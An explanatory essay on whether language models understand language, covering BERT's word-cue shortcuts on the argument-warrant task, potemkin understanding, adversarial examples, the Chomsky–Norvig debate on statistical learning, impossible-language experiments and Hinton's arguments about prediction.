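People usually leave out part of an argument. "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" depends on the premise that it is bad to get wet, which hardly anyone would bother to state. Theorists of argument call such a premise a warrant. In 2018 Ivan Habernal and colleagues published the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, and asks which warrant makes the reason support the claim. The wrong warrant makes the same reason support the opposite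 claim. One item reads:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- First warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Second warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The first warrant is correct, because if every other search engine sent its users to Google, people could not really choose to avoid it. Working this out requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice bears on monopoly, neither of which the item states. Guessing gets 50%, and in a 2018 competition only one system scored above 60%.

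BERT, a language model that Google released the same year, learned from ordinary text by filling in hidden words, and developers can train it further on a particular task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained it on ARCT's 1,210 training items 20 times, each from a different random starting point. The median run scored 71% on the test items and the best run 77%. People without training in reasoning averaged 79.8%, and people with such training 90.9%.

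Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked at the items it found easy. It seemed to be reacting to particular words in the warrants, especially "not". They measured how useful such a cue is with two numbers. Its coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in one warrant and not in the other. Its productivity is the share of *those* items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. Across the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who always picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word doesn't help, would therefore score

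0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

or 57%, without reading anything else. That is a long way from 77%, and on the test items alone "not" is a weaker cue still. But "is", "do", "are", "cannot" and other words also carried information about the answer, and a network can combine many weak cues.

Niven and Kao tested whether BERT was relying on word cues by giving it only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to follow, yet the best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They summed these figures and concluded that cues account for all of BERT's best score of 77% on the full task. The sum is rough because it relies on best runs. On the median run, adding the reason lowered the score from 67.5% to 57.4%.

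Niven and Kao's rebuilt dataset is better evidence. For each item, they added a copy that keeps the reason and both warrants but negates the claim, so the correct answer switches. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the second warrant is correct instead of the first. Each warrant is therefore right once and wrong once, so the words in the warrants alone can't indicate the answer. BERT, still trained on items with the original claims, averaged 50% on this set, and its best run scored 53%. They conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension."

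That is a fair description of what BERT learned from items in which word cues pointed to the right answer. A network of this kind might still learn to follow arguments from items without such cues. When Niven and Kao included negated claims in the training data, BERT beat chance, though they attribute this to further cues that link words in the claims to words in the warrants. They also call BERT a very strong learner. It depended less on "not" than simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore the word.

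### Shortcuts

Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave this kind of failure its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The paper opens with an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of the walls, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and could no longer tell the colours apart when the experimenters controlled for the smell. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays have likewise relied on marks that show which hospital took the picture, because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others.

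A shortcut of this sort is hard to notice from the test score alone, because it raises the score just as the intended ability would. To detect it, an examiner has to change something that should not matter, such as the paint or the hospital, and check whether the score drops.

An unbalanced test can also overstate a current model's understanding. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether LLMs could judge if definitions of technical terms were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, rejected 96.2% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 56%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On a test made up only of false definitions, it would have appeared to know the field almost perfectly. Anthropic's Claude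 Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on, erred more towards accepting definitions, including 37% of the false ones.

### Names that claim too much

The word "comprehension" was in ARCT's name before any program had taken the test. In the same period, researchers tracked progress on a set of tasks called General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). BERT and its relatives did so well on GLUE that researchers had to replace it with the harder SuperGLUE. Keller recounts that newer models soon mastered that too. A report that a system had passed the human level in "language understanding" meant that it had scored higher than humans on those tasks.

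This gives people a second reason to put "understanding" in scare quotes. They may think machines lack meaning or experience, but they may also just be objecting to a label, which requires no theory of the mind.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made this objection in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which McDermott called wishful mnemonics because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown, and is likely to be the first person misled. McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. The same test can be applied to ARCT. If it had been called "the two-warrant choice task",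 readers would have had to look for an explanation of BERT's 77% instead of taking one from the name.

The Eliza effect misleads people who use programs, much as wishful mnemonics mislead those who build them. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described the chatbot Eliza in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by searching each typed sentence for keywords and fitting parts of it into a ready-made reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, Eliza might ask whether they thought coming here would help them not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. She knew it was only a program, but that was evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

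Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, recommends in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that researchers repeatedly remind themselves what the system does. A bare model estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan points out that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He doesn't want to ban words like "know", which people apply harmlessly to much simpler devices, but he thinks they become risky with LLMs because the systems seem so human that people forget they are speaking loosely.

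Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, advises describing the systems in functional terms, by the tasks they reliably perform. Lin warns both against treating fluent text as evidence of beliefs and desires and against dismissing real abilities as parroting. The advice is sensible, but functional language can also claim too much. The sentence "BERT can pick the warrant that completes an argument" mentions no beliefs or comprehension, but it was false. The accurate claim was that BERT picked the right warrant in 77% of the items in one dataset. Claims this specific are tiresome to write, and some people doubt that anyone can avoid the word "understand" for long.

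### Potemkin understanding

A teacher can learn a lot about a student from a short exam because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A haiku, for example, is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will define the haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every one they write, so the teacher can find the mistake with one question. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what has to be true for such an exam to work on a machine.

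They start with the set X of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as every candidate definition of a haiku and every candidate poem. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that a human might have, most of them mistaken. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of questions for which the following holds:

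if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every question in S correctly must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding gives the right answer to all of them. This is guaranteed only for interpretations in F_h. Suppose that LLMs can have interpretations from a different set, F_l, and that one of these agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. An LLM with that interpretation will pass the exam and then misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and they call each piece of text that the model gets wrong a potemkin. Exams designed for people are valid for LLMs if F_l contains nothing outside F_h. BERT, for example, chose between warrants in ARCT by adding up the evidence from "not", "is" and "do". No human would do this, so Habernal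 and colleagues had no reason to guard against it.

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, among them the slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven LLMs to define each one, judged the 224 definitions themselves, and found 94.2% correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples as genuine instances or not, produce an instance under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. The potemkin rate is the share of these later answers that were wrong. Because guessing gets half of the classification answers right, the researchers double the share for that task,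 so that 1 means no better than guessing.

| Task | Average potemkin rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples (doubled) | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Producing an instance | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

After defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 27% of examples of it and failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and said so when asked.

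A model might fail like this because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no consistent idea of it. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a fresh query, to say which it was. The score was again twice the rate of disagreement. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, scored 0.03.

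Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its own answers. They doubled the rate at which the grades differed from what they should have been, and the result averaged 0.62. They regard this as a lower bound on the potemkin rate because it doesn't count wrong answers that the model grades as right.

### Criticism and newer models

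The most detailed criticism is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, which objects that people can also recite a definition without being able to apply it, as students who cram for exams often do. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The objection is good, and Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of it. In a further analysis they required several correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with the concept, and its success on later questions improved only modestly. But they did not have people do the tasks. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, although plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one.

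The post also accuses the paper of inflating its numbers by doubling them. The post halves all three columns to get error rates of 20 to 28%, although the paper describes doubling only for classification. Its author still doubts that people would make that many errors.

A weakness of the formal definition is that it makes no allowance for slips. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*, so a model that defines the haiku correctly but miscounts the syllables of one poem in a thousand counts as having potemkin understanding. People make similar slips, and we don't usually conclude from them that they never understood the concept.

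The models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026. The closest work is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tests the self-consistency of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model produces examples meant to have or lack a specified property, and later judges whether they have it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 on examples they had meant to be valid and 0.67 on those they had meant to be invalid. The average incoherence in 2025 was 0.22, which corresponds to 0.78 on the same scale, so there is no clear improvement, though the concepts and most of the models were different.

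Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed in the models' medical answers. A model can apply a wrong idea consistently, so consistency is a poor measure of correctness.

### Failures that have an incidental cause

A low score, like a high one, can come from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024) that researchers are much quicker to suspect high scores than low ones. People often conclude that an LLM lacks an ability when it fails a test, though they wouldn't conclude that a person who sings badly with a sore throat can't sing. The LLM may have failed because the task made some extra demand. For example, a model may consistently give grammatical sentences a higher probability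 than ungrammatical ones and still do badly when asked, in words, whether a sentence is grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a bias toward denying that a system is competent merely because it does the task differently from people.

Keller reports a case that fits the warning, involving stories psychologists use to test whether children can attribute false beliefs to others. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and somebody who has only seen the label should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 got such stories right. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person in the story could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that they expected chocolate. The model seemed to have learned only how such stories usually end. But a later study traced many of the errors to a failure to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. Many disappeared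 when the researchers stated this explicitly. The model's grasp of belief may therefore have been better than Ullman's test suggested.

Some potemkins could have a similar explanation. LLMs process text in chunks that often don't match syllables, and they have never heard a rhyme, so a failed poem may reflect poor access to sound. That can't fully explain potemkins, because GPT-4o could tell that its lines did not rhyme, and potemkins also appear in game theory, which involves no sounds. Models may also fail because they lack room to work things out before answering. This fits o3-mini's low incoherence, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better at producing instances than the similar DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. R1 also did worse than V3 at editing.

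### How many questions are enough?

In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham try to define understanding in a way that an examiner could actually check. They take answering questions well to be what understanding is, where others would treat it only as evidence. A scope, such as arithmetic, is a set of questions together with the probability of drawing each one. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". "I don't know" may score well or badly. It is a poor answer to 1 + 1 and an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

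- its average score is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability of a ridiculous answer is at most some tiny threshold, for example 0.001.

The second condition reflects a common complaint about LLMs, that they can give a series of expert answers and then one that no sane expert would give. Unlike the definition of potemkin understanding, it allows rare lapses. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged in 2024 that LLMs met both conditions for narrow scopes such as capital cities, but not for broader ones.

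A random sample of the questions can give high confidence that a system meets these conditions. Suppose a system's true rate of ridiculous answers is 0.001. The probability that it gets through n random questions without giving one is 0.999ⁿ. An examiner who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The system must answer 2,995 random questions without giving any ridiculous answers. If it gives one, the examiner needs about 4,740 questions in total to reach the same confidence. Checking the passing grade takes far fewer questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, a system whose true average is 0.7 or lower has less than a 5% chance of averaging 0.8 or more on 150 random questions.

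Explanations reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. Suppose the questions fall into 50 equally common types, and a sound explanation of one answer guarantees sensible answers to every question of that type. The examiner then needs to see each type only once. The chance that n random questions miss a given type is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that they miss at least one type is at most 50 × 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 342. An examiner who can choose the questions needs only 50, one of each type.

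Asking for an explanation lets an examiner ask fewer questions only if the system does what its explanation describes. The potemkin results cast doubt on that assumption. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4 asserting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, although LLMs can flawlessly explain the rule for comparing decimals. A person who could explain the rule would almost certainly follow it. With an LLM, the examiner has to test whether it does what it explains, which takes some of the questions that the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

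Random sampling protects an examiner from being misled only within the range of questions sampled. Testing BERT on another thousand items written the same way as ARCT's would have confirmed its score. The fault was in how people had written the items, and Niven and Kao found it by changing the distribution of questions.

### When is a correlation "spurious"?

The link between "not" and the right answer is an accident of how people wrote one dataset, and it doesn't hold for arguments in general. But some regularities that look just as meaningless to people do hold outside the data in which a network found them, as Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

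Researchers had known for years that changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a network classify a dog as a cat. Most people regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories and altered each training image in this way so that a network would assign it to a random category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the labels look nonsensical, and a plainly visible dog may be labelled a cat. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63% right, where guessing would get 10%.

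The new network must have learned from the invisible changes, not from what cats look like to people, because the visible content of the images had no useful connection with the labels. Those changes therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if it correlates with the right label y (+1 or −1), meaning that the average of y · f(x) over images x is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even after the worst possible small change to every image. The patterns in the experiment are useful but not robust.

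If the patterns a network uses predict the right category in photographs it has never seen, it is hard to call them spurious. People don't use these patterns because they can't see them, much as the experimenters testing whether rats see colours did not think of the smell of the paint. The smell really did go with the colour, so a rat trying to get through the maze had good reason to follow it. Following it was a shortcut only in relation to the experimenters' question. Some of what a network learns may likewise be knowledge that human perception cannot reach.

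Defenders of robustness reply that a competence built on such patterns is easy to sabotage. Anyone who can change a few pixels can make the network label the dog a cat. Preetum Nakkiran added in 2019 that some of these deceptive changes contain no useful pattern and only exploit errors in a particular network, so not every odd mistake reflects a real pattern that people miss. Training networks to withstand small changes pushes them towards features that people recognize, but it usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely someone is to tamper with the pictures. Relying on patterns nobody can see is probably acceptable for a network that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that checks faces at a border.

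## Learning language from statistics: Chomsky, Norvig and Hinton

People may be unable to see the patterns that a network finds in photographs, but linguists have described the regularities of language for centuries. Programs that learned from data still overtook programs built on those descriptions.

In the early 1970s, most attempts to turn speech into text relied on experts' rules about sounds, words and grammar. A group at IBM led by Frederick Jelinek instead estimated from recordings and text which words were most probable given the sounds, and by the end of the 1980s most of the field had followed. Members of the group then tried translation, using the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament as data. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximizes

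P(e) × P(f | e)

where P(e) is the probability of meeting e in English and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. Suppose f contains *thé fort*. "Strong tea" and "powerful tea" account for the French about equally well, but "strong tea" is far commoner in English, so the program picks it. Nobody has to write a rule about tea.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less when a subject can't be reduced to short formulas. Such formulas work astonishingly well in physics, whereas even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They also argued that speech and translation came first because people had already produced training examples by transcribing speech and translating documents for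 their own purposes.

The statistician Leo Breiman had described a similar split in his own profession in 2001. As Norvig recounts in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. One culture, to which he thought 98% of statisticians belonged, assumes the box contains a fairly simple model, such as a straight line plus noise, and uses data to estimate its parameters. The other culture uses whatever procedure predicts new cases best and doesn't expect its form to match nature's. Breiman sided with the second. He warned that conclusions drawn from a simple model describe the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model fits badly. On complex problems, many different models often fit about equally well, so a statistician can't tell from the fit which one is true.

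### Prediction and explanation

Noam Chomsky, whose theories of grammar shaped linguistics from the 1950s on, thought the engineers' success had little to do with science. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he complained that statistical work on language "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He imagined someone who studies bees by filming many swarms and running statistics on the films. This person might predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but the bee scientists would not mind, because they are not trying to make that sort of prediction. In a lecture the year before, part of which appears in *Straw men and Bee Science*, Chomsky had used physics as his example. He argued that physicists learned about motion from idealized cases like the frictionless slope, and would have learned little from films of whatever was happening outside the window.

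In the bee example, Chomsky concedes that the statistical approach may be more accurate and denies only that accuracy amounts to an explanation.

Norvig replied that science has always valued both. He picked a random article from the journal *Science*, which described a better electrode for light-emitting displays, then looked at the rest of the issue, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes. He judged all of them to be more about modelling the world accurately than about insight, though he warned that he might be biased. This is the weakest part of his reply, because the people who built the electrode already had a theory of how electrons behave in it, and Chomsky thinks linguistics needs a theory of that kind.

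Norvig does better on whether a statistical model can explain anything. Newton's law of gravity contains a constant that physicists had to estimate from noisy measurements, so in a sense they trained it on data. The ideal gas law,

P = NkT / V

gives the pressure P of N molecules at temperature T in a volume V, where k is a constant. It ignores the path of every molecule and summarizes them statistically, and it gives more insight than a list of their movements would. So probability is no obstacle to explanation.

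But both of these laws are very short, whereas a model that predicts each word from the two before it needs 10¹⁵ probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Norvig's own example from spelling shows how larger models can give less insight. In a trillion words of English, *ie* is almost four times as common as *ei*, so someone who always writes *ie* will be right 79.3% of the time. Adding the exception "except after c" lowers this to 75.3%, because words like "science" and "ancient" make *cie* nearly three times as common as *cei*. Norvig says that a table of four-letter sequences could be ten times more accurate than such rules, but would offer no concise insight into how spelling works.

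If Norvig is right, no short theory will ever predict what people say, because most of what there is to know about a language is detail. Chomsky's 1981 theory used a single switch, on in Spanish and off in English, to explain why Spanish speakers can say *tengo hambre* ("have hunger") without a pronoun. But English speakers drop pronouns too, as in the text message "Running late". Dictionaries say that "quake" takes no object, but someone has written "It quaked her bowels". A grammar that sorts sentences into right and wrong must either ignore that sentence or accept many bad ones, while a probabilistic grammar can treat it as rare. Speakers also know that an important football match is a "big game" and not a "large game", and Norvig thinks an adult knows billions of facts like this.

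Chomsky could accept all these examples. He wants to explain the capacity for language that children are born with, and messy usage doesn't show that this capacity is messy. Physicists likewise learned more by ignoring friction at first, even though it is everywhere. But some of Chomsky's arguments against statistics have failed. In 1957 he argued that statistics could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, from the same words in reverse, because nobody had ever said either. Pereira later trained a small statistical model on newspaper text, and it rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable.

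Norvig also suggested that people might still learn from a model too big to read by studying where it succeeds and fails, and how its learning depends on the data. Linguists have since done this to test one of Chomsky's claims.

### Languages that no human speaks

In March 2023, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Chomsky holds that children learn a language quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they will consider. This limit is an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on certain rules when the data allow several. For example, the rules of human languages refer to phrases, which can contain other phrases, and never seem to require a speaker to count words. A learner that picks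 up a counting rule as easily as a phrase-based one lacks the human bias, and in Chomsky's view it cannot help explain why human languages are as they are.

The only experiment the article linked to was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who had trained an older type of network on English with parts of the sentences reversed. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a much larger test. They altered English text by fixed rules to make a range of impossible languages, some of which appear here in simplified form:

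| Language | Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy his He bookshelf cleans very |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | very He bookshelf his messy cleans |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker R runs backwards | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
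| Word hop | A marker for the verb's ending comes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

They trained GPT-2 small, a model with a little over 100 million weights, five times on each language, from different random starting points. They measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal. The surprisal of a word w is −log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words.

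Unaltered English always had the lowest perplexity in its group. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles, but the reversed languages came close to English and the differences for the hop languages were minimal. Kallini and colleagues examined the hop languages more closely and found that GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came straight after the verb. They also took the internal numbers that the model computed for a plural subject and inserted them while it processed a singular one, to see where this changed the predicted marker. This showed that the model had developed the same mechanism for the counting rules as for the natural rule, but later in training. They concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards natural language, probably because training to predict the next word favours information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close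 together.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same results. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle amounts to a separate arbitrary language for every sentence length, so any learner would struggle with them. Only the languages with a simple unnatural rule test Chomsky's idea, and GPT-2 learned several of those almost as well as English. The linguist Tim Hunter has pointed out a further flaw. In the natural version of the hop language, the marker comes directly after the verb, which a learner can get right without knowing anything about phrases, so the experiment compares one rule about word positions with another. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Evelina Leivada and colleagues,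 2025) notes that Hunter's reanalysis doesn't settle whether LLMs prefer rules based on phrases.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, extended the test to more languages and found some human-like biases but not full alignment with human learning. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla compared nine languages, from Finnish to Hebrew, with six impossible versions of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In seven of the nine languages, it did no better on the real language than on the fully reversed version. This count treats small and large differences equally, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings differed from those of Kallini and colleagues in ways that could have changed the results. They add, reasonably,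 that a real preference should not depend on such settings. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large advantage for natural language over reversed text, but from a single training run per language.

All of these experiments used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tried larger models. The figures show how much higher each model's perplexity was on the impossible language than on its natural counterpart:

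| Language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Word hop | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

For rules that a learner can work out, the gap shrinks as the models grow. The Llama model even did slightly better on fully reversed sentences than on ordinary ones. Jia and colleagues see this as support for Chomsky's claim, but they started with models already trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, whereas Kallini and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Someone who knows English can learn to read it backwards as a kind of code, but that is little evidence of how easily a child could acquire backwards English as a first language.

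The human side of the comparison is also less clear than Chomsky's phrase suggests. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers some real rules of Italian and some invented ones that required counting words. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), by Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt, describes how such studies looked for a difference in Broca's area, a brain region involved in syntax, and Musso's team found one. Yet the volunteers learned the "impossible" rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones, as Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the experiment with GPT-2, point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). If people can learn such a rule as a puzzle, a model that learns it is not obviously different from them. Futrell and Mahowald take the evidence to show that the biases needed for language can be soft preferences that are also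 useful for other tasks.

None of this shows that a statistical learner is worse at language. Bowers and Mitchell argue that LLMs are bad *models of humans*, and a learner could be a bad model of humans because it can master more languages than they can. This breadth has a disadvantage, however, because a learner that expects certain rules needs fewer examples when those rules hold. Bowers and Mitchell say that LLMs need "many orders of magnitude" more text than children do.

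### Fewer connections, more knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, assumed for most of his career that the brain learned better than his programs did. He changed his mind in 2023. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, while Hinton estimated that the systems behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet he reckoned that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, Fortune (2023) reported. He told the television journalist Scott Pelley, in an exchange quoted by Digital Scholarship, that this suggests the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

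If the figures are right, a network with a hundredth of the brain's connections and a hundred times its knowledge holds ten thousand times as much knowledge per connection. Hinton infers that backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, may be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. He hedges with "may" and "maybe", and his argument doesn't support a firmer claim.

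Few people would now dispute that a chatbot can answer factual questions on more subjects than any one person. Comparing its connections with a brain's is harder to defend. A weight in a network is one number, while a connection in the brain is a living structure with its own chemistry, and nobody knows how many numbers it would take to describe what it does. People also use their connections to stay upright, recognize their friends' faces and tie their shoelaces. Hinton counts all of these connections but only the knowledge that can be put into words, which is the kind chatbots specialize in. No experiment has measured how much a brain stores per connection, so the ten-thousandfold advantage is only an impression.

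The comparison also leaves out how much each learner has read. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of GPT-3's training text as 570 gigabytes. At six characters a word, that is about 95 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day about 2,200 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which the same person would need about 250,000 years to read. A child probably meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 had roughly a thousand times as much text as a child, and Llama 3 about a hundred thousand times as much.

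So the machine's learning algorithm looks better if connections are the scarce resource, and the child's if words of experience are. Hinton had remarked in 2014 that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections to set, but a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds. Chomsky had once used similar figures against statistical learning, arguing that no child could learn a billion parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds. Norvig answered that a learner can adjust huge numbers of parameters at once.

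On data, Hinton replies that a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while an untrained network starts with random numbers, so the fair comparison is between a person and a trained network when both face something new. Even GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. This is a good reply, but evolution can't have supplied much knowledge in the form that training does. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, and most of them have nothing to do with language. Whatever evolution contributes must be very compact, as Chomsky would expect.

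A model may need less text to learn language than its developers give it. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BabyLM, a collection designed to be closer in size to what a child encounters, and the model still learned a good deal of grammar. Perhaps most of the trillions of words that developers use go into learning facts. Researchers have partly tested how much text a model needs to learn grammar, but no model trained on only as much text as a child encounters has matched a child's overall command of language.

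### What it takes to predict a word

Hinton's second argument, in Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, is that "to predict the next symbol, you have to understand what's been said." He contrasts LLMs with old-fashioned autocomplete, which stored triples of words and looked up which word most often came third. An LLM can't predict the first word of an answer that way, because most questions are new.

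Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, made the same case in 2023 using the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. Sutskever argued that a model that can predict the name must have followed the plot. More generally, he claimed that predicting text well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the people who wrote it and what they were thinking.

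This is plausible as a claim about perfect prediction, but real models are trained to reduce their average error, and the murderer's name barely affects it. If a model treats eight suspects as equally likely, the name adds 3 bits of error. If the other 80,000 words add 4 bits each, the name accounts for less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. A network could become very good at predicting novels without learning to solve murders. Sutskever's best answer is that whatever helps with the name also helps with countless other sentences about motives and lies, and that once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by learning the hard ones.

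A similar disagreement came up at a workshop on GPT-3 in 2020. Tamkin and colleagues report that some participants expected that language models would always fall back on spurious correlations. Another replied that a large enough body of text contains "natural experiments", like those economists use to infer causes without running trials.

Hinton uses an experiment to argue that a system can surpass the people it learned from. He trained a network to recognize handwritten digits after giving half of the training examples the wrong label, and its error rate still fell to 5% or less. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, half of the pictures of a 7 are labelled "7" and only about 5.6% are labelled with any given wrong digit, so the network can learn the right answer. But if most of the 7s were labelled "1", the network would learn to make the same mistake. By analogy,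 an LLM may avoid the random mistakes of the people it learned from, but prediction alone would not free it from an error that nearly everyone makes.

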